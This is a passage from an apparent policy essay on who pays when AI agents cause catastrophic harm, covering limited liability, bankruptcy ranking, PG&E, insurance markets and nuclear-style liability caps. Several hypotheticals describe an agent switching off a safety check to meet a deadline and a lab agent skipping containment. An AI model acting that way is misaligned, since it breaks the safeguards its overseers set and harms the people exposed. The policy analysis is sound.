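The developer saves $980 million a year by choosing the design that could cause $1 trillion of harm over the one that could cause $20 billion. That choice also makes the developer much less likely to go bankrupt, so a board that cared only about avoiding bankruptcy would choose the same design.

Firms' weak incentive to insure is another reason to doubt that fear of ruin is enough. A developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1% annual risk of a $100 billion judgment could in principle buy full cover for a fair premium of $1 billion a year. But without insurance it could pay only $20 billion of the judgment, so $800 million of the premium would protect only its victims. Shavell shows that firms with few enough assets rationally buy no cover, even if they dislike risk. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

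Liability deters a firm least when it is already in financial trouble. If a developer expects to run out of money next year unless it releases an agent, its owners have little left to lose in an accident. They would collect the profits if the agent worked but leave outsiders to bear most of the harm if it didn't.

### Managers who could lose their jobs

The risk of losing their jobs gives managers a reason to invest in safety that does not depend on the firm's assets. A chief executive whose agent shuts down hospitals will probably lose her job, and other shareholders bear most of the cost of safety measures. Suppose she owns 1% of the $20 billion developer. Under strict liability, her share of the testing programme costs her $1.5 million a year and saves her $1 million in expected damages, a net loss of $500,000. If an accident would certainly end her job, the programme also cuts her yearly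 chance of losing it by half a percentage point. That makes up for the loss if the job is worth $100 million to her. If she owns only 0.1% of the company, a job worth $10 million is enough.

So managers may take more care than their shareholders would like. But boards also dismiss chief executives who fall behind competitors. If the testing programme delays the agent and adds more than half a percentage point to the chief executive's chance of being dismissed for falling behind, worrying about her job makes her less careful. That worry also gives her no reason to reduce a $100 billion disaster to a $50 billion one if either would get her fired. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison could influence people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake, though he notes that criminal penalties are costly for society.

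### Harm beyond any court

In all these examples, courts still exist and can take whatever the developer has. But an agent running experiments in a biology laboratory might skip a containment check to finish on time and let a lethal virus escape, even if it had no interest in power. If the virus killed a million people, their families could still sue and share the developer's $20 billion, but there might be no judge or plaintiffs left if it killed most of humanity.

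Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that victims of a large enough catastrophe could not enforce an award, because the developer would be bankrupt or the legal system would no longer function. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and adds that governments could not keep a promise to pay compensation for an existential catastrophe either.

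If the harm destroys the courts, victims cannot sue, so the developer's expected payment falls to zero. The developer's expected damages are $20 million a year for a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident, but zero for the same chance of human extinction. A lesser catastrophe could also reduce the developer's assets, $A$, because its data centres are worth little without customers or electricity.

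The developer's leaders would presumably die too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid the risk. But each of them would lose only their own life and those of family and friends, while the risk falls on eight billion people. Leaders who expect a competitor to release an equally dangerous agent may also think that holding back would barely improve their own chances of survival.

Nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe, so developers would have to pay for the risk beforehand. Weil wants courts to charge them for that risk when a smaller accident reveals the danger, while Trout would have developers pay a fee for each large training run.

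## Limited liability and what a court can reach

The developer in the data-centre case can pay its victims at most $20 billion. Investors value the largest real developers at more than $1 trillion, but even they might not be able to pay for several $100 billion accidents. A valuation is the price of all a company's shares, and shareholders don't owe the company's debts. Victims can collect only from what the company itself is still worth after the accident, and they must share that with its other creditors.

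### Valuations and cash

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Two investors told Reuters that it had sought a $1.5 trillion valuation, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that it had raised about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion by early November. CNBC's sources soon put the total at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. All these figures come from unnamed sources.

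OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, according to press reports summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At that rate, $15 billion covers about four months of losses. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. At the latest rate, its losses would pass that amount in under three years. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but it is a private company and publishes no balance sheet, so a future victim cannot look up how much is left.

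Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned to place another $26 billion worth with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together these sales would raise about $105 billion, so Anthropic probably had well over $200 billion soon after the listing, less than a fifth of its market value of about $1.3 trillion.

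The money Anthropic raised could pay for the $100 billion accident twice, but the company intends to spend it. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 for computing, and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Victims could not seize the computers Anthropic rents, because they belong to the suppliers.

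Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, less than Anthropic had after its listing. But Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion that year, mostly from advertising, and it owns many of its data centres. It could borrow against those profits or sell assets, so it could survive an accident that would ruin most other developers.

Victims can collect more than a company's cash. In a US bankruptcy, a company that cannot pay its creditors can give them its shares, so they can end up owning the business. The $A$ in the formula for a firm's expected payment is therefore closer to what the whole company would be worth just after the accident, minus what it owes to others. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion before its agent causes $300 billion of harm. If the business is still worth $400 billion afterward, the victims can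 collect the full $300 billion. If regulators ban the agent, customers leave and the best engineers join competitors, the business might be worth only $100 billion, and the victims can collect at most a third of what they lost.

AI valuations can fall quickly even without an accident. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October 2026 that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion.

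Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have much less money. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was reportedly close to raising $12 billion in October, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Even if DeepSeek had all $12 billion, American victims might have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce their judgment. Universities and hobbyists also release models, and they have almost no assets to lose. Small deployers have even less money, and the IT contractor's $2 million would be a substantial sum for a business with a handful of employees.

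### Who gets paid first

Bankruptcy law ranks a company's creditors. Secured lenders come first, because they can take the property the company pledged as collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Accident victims are usually unsecured creditors, along with suppliers and most bondholders, and all of them receive the same fraction of what they are owed. Shareholders get whatever remains.

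Suppose the developer's $20 billion in assets includes data centres that it has pledged as collateral for a $4 billion loan. It owes $100 billion to victims and $50 billion to suppliers and bondholders, including computing companies whose contracts it can no longer honour.

| Creditor | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Lawyers and others who run the bankruptcy | $1 billion | $1 billion |
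| Victims | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Suppliers and bondholders | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Shareholders | nothing fixed | $0 |

The victims collect half of the developer's assets and a tenth of their losses. Long computing contracts can therefore reduce what victims recover in two ways, by using up the developer's cash and by creating rival claims. But Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments would produce less than $800 billion of claims, because a supplier that can rent its computers to someone else loses much less than the contract price.

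Secured debt weakens incentives for safety as well as compensation for victims. The lender in the table gets its money back however badly the agent behaves, so it has little reason to ask how the developer tested the agent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the company hopes to use debt at some point (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Some legal scholars want tort victims to rank ahead of secured lenders, which would give lenders a reason to check the testing. Lenders might respond by owning the data centres and renting them to the developer, which would put the buildings out of victims' reach again.

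### PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, is an example of a large company that suddenly owed more than it could easily pay. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E's shares fell from about $48 to less than $10 in ten weeks. The company estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion for that fire and earlier ones. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, even though it listed assets of about $71 billion against debts of about $52 billion.

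PG&E settled with three groups. Insurers, and hedge funds that had bought insurers' claims, accepted $11 billion for claims of about $20 billion. Local governments received $1 billion. A trust for people who had lost relatives, homes or businesses in fires PG&E caused was supposed to receive $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. This made the victims, through the trust, large shareholders in the company. When PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, the trust's shares were worth a little over $4 billion instead of $6.75 billion.

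PG&E's shares later recovered, and the victims' trust sold the ones it held. By 2024 it was paying victims about 70% of what it had decided they were owed, or roughly $14 billion of nearly $20 billion. Most bondholders received new or continuing bonds for the full amount they had lent, and the old shareholders kept part of the company. Shareholders normally get nothing until creditors have received everything, but the victims had voted for a settlement that fixed the total before the trust valued their individual claims. They also faced a deadline, because PG&E needed court approval of its bankruptcy plan by 30 June 2020 to join a new state wildfire fund.

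An AI developer's victims would probably recover less than PG&E's did. PG&E's customers could not get their electricity through another company's wires, so PG&E kept earning money throughout its bankruptcy, and California needed the company to survive. A business using an agent that had just shut down several hospitals could switch to a competitor's the same day. The government might rescue a developer that the army or much of the economy depended on, but it could do so without paying the victims in full.

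### Subsidiaries and piercing the veil

Limited liability lets someone invest $1,000 in a company run by strangers without also risking a house, and few large companies could raise money if investors had to take that risk. The rule also puts money that has already left the company out of reach. Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, according to WGCU, for about $1.9 billion at the offer price. A future victim could reach that money only by proving that a founder personally committed a tort, since limited liability does not excuse people from their own wrongs.

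Companies can own shares too, so limited liability can protect a parent company from claims by its subsidiary's victims. Alphabet keeps its self-driving cars in a separate company, Waymo, but develops Gemini inside Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. If Alphabet moved its agents into a new subsidiary with $1 billion, victims might be able to collect only that amount.

Courts can sometimes make a company's owner pay what the company owes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually look for an owner who treated the company's money as their own, left the company with too little money for its business, or used it to commit fraud. Underfunding alone is often not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New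 York's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 cases and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40%, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

A parent can also be liable for what it does itself. If Google's engineers trained the agent and a subsidiary only sold it, a victim could sue Google for careless training. It is also hard for a parent to move liability to a subsidiary after an accident. Johnson & Johnson put claims over its talcum powder into a new subsidiary in 2021, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy two days later. Courts rejected three bankruptcies of this kind, most recently in 2025, but they might well have respected a subsidiary that had itself run the talc business for years.

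### Do firms take advantage of it?

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied how protecting parent companies from liability affects their subsidiaries' pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution unless a court pierces the veil or the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling protected parents there much more than elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents gained protection. These plants seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and do not seem to have produced more goods.

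This is good evidence because judges changed the rule for reasons that had little to do with any particular plant. But pollution in the two groups of regions might have diverged anyway, and the data come from the plants' own reports. The effect is also modest. Most firms did not start dumping chemicals as soon as their parent companies were shielded from liability, perhaps because regulators could still fine them. Emissions also happen every day, while a catastrophic agent error may never happen during a manager's career, so the 5% to 9% figure indicates the likely direction of the effect for AI but not its size.

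Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins reported a larger response in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They used workers' exposure to carcinogens to measure each industry's long-term hazards, and compared the number of small firms in each industry in 1967 and 1980, as liability for such hazards was growing. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20%. A large chemical company could reduce its liability by leaving the most dangerous work to a small firm with few assets.

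Ringleb and Wiggins's study is less convincing than Akey and Appel's because dangerous industries differ from safe ones in many ways. New safety and environmental rules arrived during the same years and often treated small firms more leniently, which could have produced the same pattern. Ringleb and Wiggins also counted firms, so they did not show that the small firms caused more harm.

A firm with $2 million cannot train a frontier model, so small companies are unlikely to take over that part of the industry. Using an agent is much cheaper. A data-centre owner with billions in assets could hire the contractor to run the maintenance agent, and the owner's lawyers would then argue that only the contractor was careless. If AI firms respond to liability as Ringleb and Wiggins think chemical firms did, more of the dangerous work will go to small deployers like the contractor.

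### Making shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed abolishing limited liability for torts. A bank that lends to a company knows it cannot collect from the shareholders, so it can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee. A stroke patient in an ambulance who is harmed by the company's error had no agreement with the company in which to ask for such protection. They would keep limited liability for contracts but make shareholders cover any tort damages the company could not pay.

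Each shareholder would owe only a part of the unpaid damages, in proportion to their stake. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion before an accident, and victims are still owed $80 billion after it has paid everything it can. Someone who owned $10,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $800. A founder with 1% of the company would owe $800 million. No shareholder would have to cover what another couldn't pay, so investors could still buy shares without checking who else owned them. But they would have a reason to ask how much damage the developer's agents could do, and shares in a reckless developer would sell for less.

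Critics replied that the rule would be hard to enforce. Janet Cooper Alexander argued in 1992 that state courts would often lack power over shareholders who lived elsewhere, so the proposal would probably need a federal law. Suing millions of people for $800 each would also cost too much, although a statute could make brokers collect the money, much as they withhold tax.

Joseph Grundfest raised a harder problem the same year. Investors whom US courts cannot reach would pay more for the shares than other people, so they would end up owning them. Everyone else could avoid becoming shareholders by using financial contracts that track the share price. Hansmann and Kraakman had tried to prevent a different kind of evasion, in which shareholders sell just before they become liable. They would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers learned that claims were very likely, if that happened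 before anyone filed a claim. This would stop most late sellers from escaping liability, but it does little about a wealthy investor who uses an offshore company from the beginning.

The rule would also make it more expensive for developers to raise money. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as its purpose, because the extra cost reflects harm that outsiders now bear without compensation. Shares have traded under similar rules before. California made shareholders pay a proportional part of company debts until 1931, and investors traded American Express shares for decades before it gave up unlimited liability in 1965. But neither case involved financing anything like a frontier developer, or markets in which money can move abroad in seconds.

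Many of the people who paid would have no control over the developer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share owned by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Paypers, so other investors would pay about 90% of the bill. Index funds, which buy shares automatically, may take up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of 2026, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times. A pension saver in such a fund will not read an agent's test results. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have staff who could read them, and under this proposal each company would put some of its own assets at risk when it invested.

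Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, who would include the stroke patient. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance. The patient would also still rank behind secured lenders in a bankruptcy.

### Companies run by AI agents

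Arbel and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, a new kind of company run by AI agents, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would have identifiable human owners, but it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official action would need a digital certificate that only the A-corp's agents could use. A manager agent could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100 but not to sign a lease.

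Arbel and colleagues defend the A-corp by arguing that making humans liable is not enough. An agent working unsupervised for weeks makes thousands of decisions that its owner never sees, so threatening the owner has little effect on those decisions. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals. If it had to pay damages, the agents would have less to work with, so capable agents should take precautions even if they cared nothing about the law. They should also be careful about which other agents they trusted with the certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money and disappear. Under their proposal, human owners would still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted.

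The argument works best for frequent, affordable mistakes. An A-corp that pays $500 for each botched update will either improve or go broke. Agents have almost no chance to learn from a one-in-a-million disaster, and most A-corps that ignore the risk will prosper. An A-corp with few assets would be as judgment-proof as any other poor company. The argument also assumes that agents weigh future losses sensibly, but the maintenance agent switched off a safety check to meet a deadline.

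Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned about defendants like this in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), after the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots. They feared that people would use electronic persons to avoid liability, and that victims would win judgments against robots that owned nothing. At present, the hospitals can collect the contractor's $2 million. If the contractor put the agent into an A-corp that held $5,000 and whose owners had ordinary limited liability, the hospitals might collect only $5,000 unless they could show that the contractor itself had been careless.

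A legislature could require each A-corp to hold enough assets to pay for the damage its agents might do. Corporations exist only because the law creates them, as Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, so a statute that created A-corps could also set conditions for them. For an agent with access to every machine in a data centre, the required assets would be far more than most contractors own.

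## Insurance, industry pools and government cover

A contractor without the assets to pay for its agent's mistakes could buy insurance. In the smaller version of the data-centre accident, the contractor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. An insurer covering the full amount would expect to pay out an average of $20,000 a year, so it would charge at least that much. The contractor would then pay for the risk to the hospitals every year, whether or not an accident happened.

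The insurer would also want to know how the contractor uses the agent. If limiting the number of machines the agent can update at once would halve the harm, the insurer would save an expected $10,000 a year and could offer the contractor most of that as a discount. Without insurance, the limit would save the contractor nothing, because even the smaller judgment would bankrupt it. The insurer could also refuse to cover any agent that can switch off safety checks.

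Insurance can make firms careless too, which economists call moral hazard. A contractor with full cover loses little in an accident, so it has no financial reason to take precautions that the insurer cannot see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, December 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer's work, or pay for safety research. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so monitoring might work less well on reluctant customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not pay for the research.

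A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the law leaves the banks without a claim, the premium won't reflect their losses. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI raises this objection to a draft state report, which had suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

### Too few buyers and too few sellers

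Without insurance, the contractor can lose only its $2 million, an expected loss of $200 a year, so it has no financial reason to pay $20,000 for cover. Developers that cannot pay damages in full also have reason to buy too little insurance.

Developers may also underestimate the risk. Trout compares the race between them to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The developer that builds the most powerful agents fastest may likewise be the one that most underestimates the risk, and overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance.

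Insurers have reason to limit cover for AI agent errors because they prefer losses that hit only a few customers at a time. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance each year of losing $1 million, expects to pay $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same agent and one fault would hit them all, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

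The insurer has to keep that $10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, premiums have to rise by $500 million, to six times the expected loss. AI agents create this problem because so many businesses rely on models from the same few developers.

### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Most businesses had no policy written for AI. According to Trout, brokers expected ordinary policies to cover most AI accidents so far, because those policies did not exclude AI. General liability policies pay for injuries and property damage, while technology companies buy separate cover for clients' financial losses from faulty work. Insurers could still argue that an AI loss falls outside the wording, though US courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

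Insurers began closing this gap in 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. If the contractor's insurer adopted such an exclusion, the stroke patient might not be able to collect even from the contractor's policy.

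New companies offer the cover that older ones are dropping. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. In 2025, AIUC advertised policies of up to $50 million, enough to cover a quarter of the $200 million loss. Legal uncertainty makes these policies harder to price. Law360 describes a wave of state bills in 2026 that would create new rights to sue over AI, while a presidential order from December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

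The developers themselves have little cover for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion accident. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and an insurer might well classify the data-centre shutdown as one.

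Insurers could offer more than this, but not enough for the worst accidents. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of property and liability cover. That much cover would double what victims could collect from the developer with $20 billion in assets. It would also make the $150 million testing programme worthwhile for that developer under strict liability, provided the premium fell when the developer tested more. But Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so insurance would add little to what their victims could recover. Trout concludes that the leading developers' overconfidence and their race for customers are stronger arguments for compulsory insurance than their limited assets.

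### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking and data breaches for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that this did little to make customers safer. Most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers judged a company's defences from long questionnaires, which often did not show whether it had set up a safeguard properly. Insurers were reluctant to inspect more closely because a customer could move to a less demanding competitor.

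As a result, premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record.

Trout views the same market more favourably. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. The CrowdStrike outage did not raise premiums much. But claims surged in 2020 and 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers failed to predict ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, while Trout mostly blames the pandemic.

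Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can price its business correctly overall without making any customer safer. If the contractor's premium is based on its revenue, having an engineer check the agent's work doesn't lower the premium. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages firms from using dangerous agents so widely. An insurer can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, standard practice.

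Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers than cyber risk, because many AI incidents never become public and experts disagree about which safeguards work. This is a serious problem for an insurer that covers thousands of contractors, each too small to justify a week of an expert's time. An insurer could send engineers to each frontier developer, because there are few of them and their potential losses are large. Insurers' record with cyber risk is therefore weaker evidence against insuring developers than against insuring the businesses that use their agents.

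### Texas oil wells

Governments can deal with the shortage of buyers by making cover compulsory. Under a financial responsibility requirement, a firm must hold insurance, a bond or set-aside funds before it can carry on a risky activity. Texas imposed one on its oil and gas producers in 2001, after years in which many had paid a small fee instead.

A producer has to plug its wells when they run dry because unplugged wells can leak into groundwater. A small producer could leave that job to the state by going bankrupt first. Under the new rule, most producers bought a bond, a promise by a financial company to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer did not clean up. A producer with ten wells or fewer could post $25,000 to cover them all, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000. The bond company could try to recover its money from the producer, so it had reason to charge financially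 weak firms more or turn them away.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the rule's effects. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, and renewal dates differed, so Boomhower could compare firms already subject to the rule with firms that were not yet subject to it. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil output by about 4% on average.

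The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small producers and barely changed among large ones. Many of the firms that left had the worst environmental records. Larger producers with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive wells that may have done more harm than good stopped producing.

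This is strong evidence that compulsory cover can change an industry, but producers have also found ways to avoid their liabilities. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a study of well sales across the US, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. Bonds are also often too small to cover the clean-up. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* looked at large bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020 and counted $281 million in bonds against $1.6 billion in clean-up costs, by the companies' own estimates.

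The Texas result applies best to small deployers like the contractor. If a rule required the contractor to insure against the $200 million accident, the insurance would cost $20,000 a year at a fair price, and the contractor might stay in business with a more careful agent. At six times the fair price, it would cost $120,000 a year, more than the contractor pays for the agent. The contractor might then go back to using technicians, which would be a good outcome only if the agent was dangerous enough to justify the higher premium.

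Bonds for plugging wells are also a poor model for covering AI catastrophes. Every well eventually needs plugging, the cost is fairly predictable, and inspectors record violations every year, so a bond company can tell good producers from bad ones. A reckless AI developer and a careful one may both go ten years without a catastrophe, so a guarantor would have to judge their agents and engineers instead of their track records.

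### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. Each would need a policy of perhaps $2 billion or more, with no exclusion for harms such as infrastructure failures or biological weapons. He warns against requiring every AI business to carry $100 million of cover, because insurers could fit such small policies into their existing business and wait to see what claims came in.

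He would also stop developers from using a captive, an insurance company that covers only the firm that owns it. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would technically satisfy the rule, but an insurer owned by the developer is unlikely to question the developer's plans.

There may be no insurer willing to offer the policy. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, he would have the government require insurance companies to share the risk through a joint association, probably at a higher price.

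Five developers could fund a $2 billion policy through a mutual insurer with $400 million each, a small sum for companies their size. They could lend it engineers who understood the models, and each would want the others to be careful with the shared money. But they would also choose its managers. Trout notes that under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge a firm by what its competitors do. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

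### How nuclear power arranges its cover

Civilian nuclear power combines compulsory insurance, industry payments and a government promise to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. In the 1950s, private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability. At first the government promised $500 million of cover on top of $60 million of private insurance, but Congress later replaced most of that promise with payments from the industry.

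The table gives the limits for large commercial reactors in 2026.

| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The pool of insurers that covers the plant |
| Next $15.8 billion or so | The owners of all the roughly 95 reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody has to pay unless Congress acts |

The first layer is insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that inspects the plants it covers. Plant owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident has used up the first. Every owner can then be charged up to the same maximum per reactor, wherever the accident happened and however safe its own plants are. Owners pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so victims of a large accident could wait more than six years for all of the money.

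Above the cap, the Act commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. A later Congress would still have to vote for the money, and could try to recover it from the industry. If an accident did $100 billion of harm, victims could count on $16.3 billion, and the rest would depend on Congress. Accidents can cost this much. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost more than ¥21 trillion (then about $190 billion), including dismantling the reactors.

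European countries have a similar arrangement with lower limits. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million from the member countries together.

The cap is a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for the risk above it. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Other economists' estimates are several times as large, and every estimate depends on a guess about how often the worst accidents happen. An AI developer's subsidy under the same cap could be far larger. If an agent had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, the expected harm above the cap would be $837 million a year (1% of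 the uncovered $83.7 billion).

Sharing the second layer gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' reactors, and nuclear operators watch one another closely. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created, inspects plants and shares safety lessons. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how INPO helped oust a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. After its warnings went unheeded, INPO took them to the company's board and the regulator.

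The shared payments probably deserve only part of the credit. They came into force in 1977, but the industry founded INPO only in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island frightened the public and the regulator. The mutual that insures utilities against damage to their own plants also requires its members to join INPO. Perhaps most importantly, utilities have traditionally sold power in separate regions, so one could help another without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses.

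### Trout's cap on developers' liability

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed adapting the nuclear system to AI. His rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law would define them in advance, for example by the amount of damage or the type of system harmed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over this kind of definition.

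The developer's liability would be strict, so victims of the data-centre accident would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so the contractor and the data centre would owe outsiders nothing. Insurers would then have to cover only one company for each accident instead of several, so they could offer that company more cover. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure it.

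Making the developer solely liable does little to weaken a small deployer's incentive to take care, because the contractor already expected to pay only a dollar a year for its part in a $100 billion accident. But a large bank running the agent would lose its reason to supervise it for the sake of outsiders, unless the developer wrote one into their contract. Trout argues that developers can generally prevent these accidents more cheaply than deployers, and that deployers can do less as agents become more independent. However, a bank still decides which of its systems an agent can access.

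A legal cap on liability need not reduce what developers expect to pay, because bankruptcy already limits it. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay on its own. A developer with $20 billion and a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion accident now expects to pay at most $200 million a year. With a $60 billion cap and enough insurance to meet it, the developer and its insurers together would expect to pay $600 million a year. For a company as rich as Alphabet, though, the same cap could be lower than what victims can recover now, and would then subsidize the developers best able to pay.

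Trout thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. He offers no measurements to support this, and the claim is doubtful when applied to precautions that limit damage. With a $200 billion cap, a developer would have no financial reason to cut a possible disaster's damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, since it would owe $200 billion either way. Private insurers could supply only about a tenth of $200 billion, so someone else would have to cover the rest.

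### The state as a paid insurer

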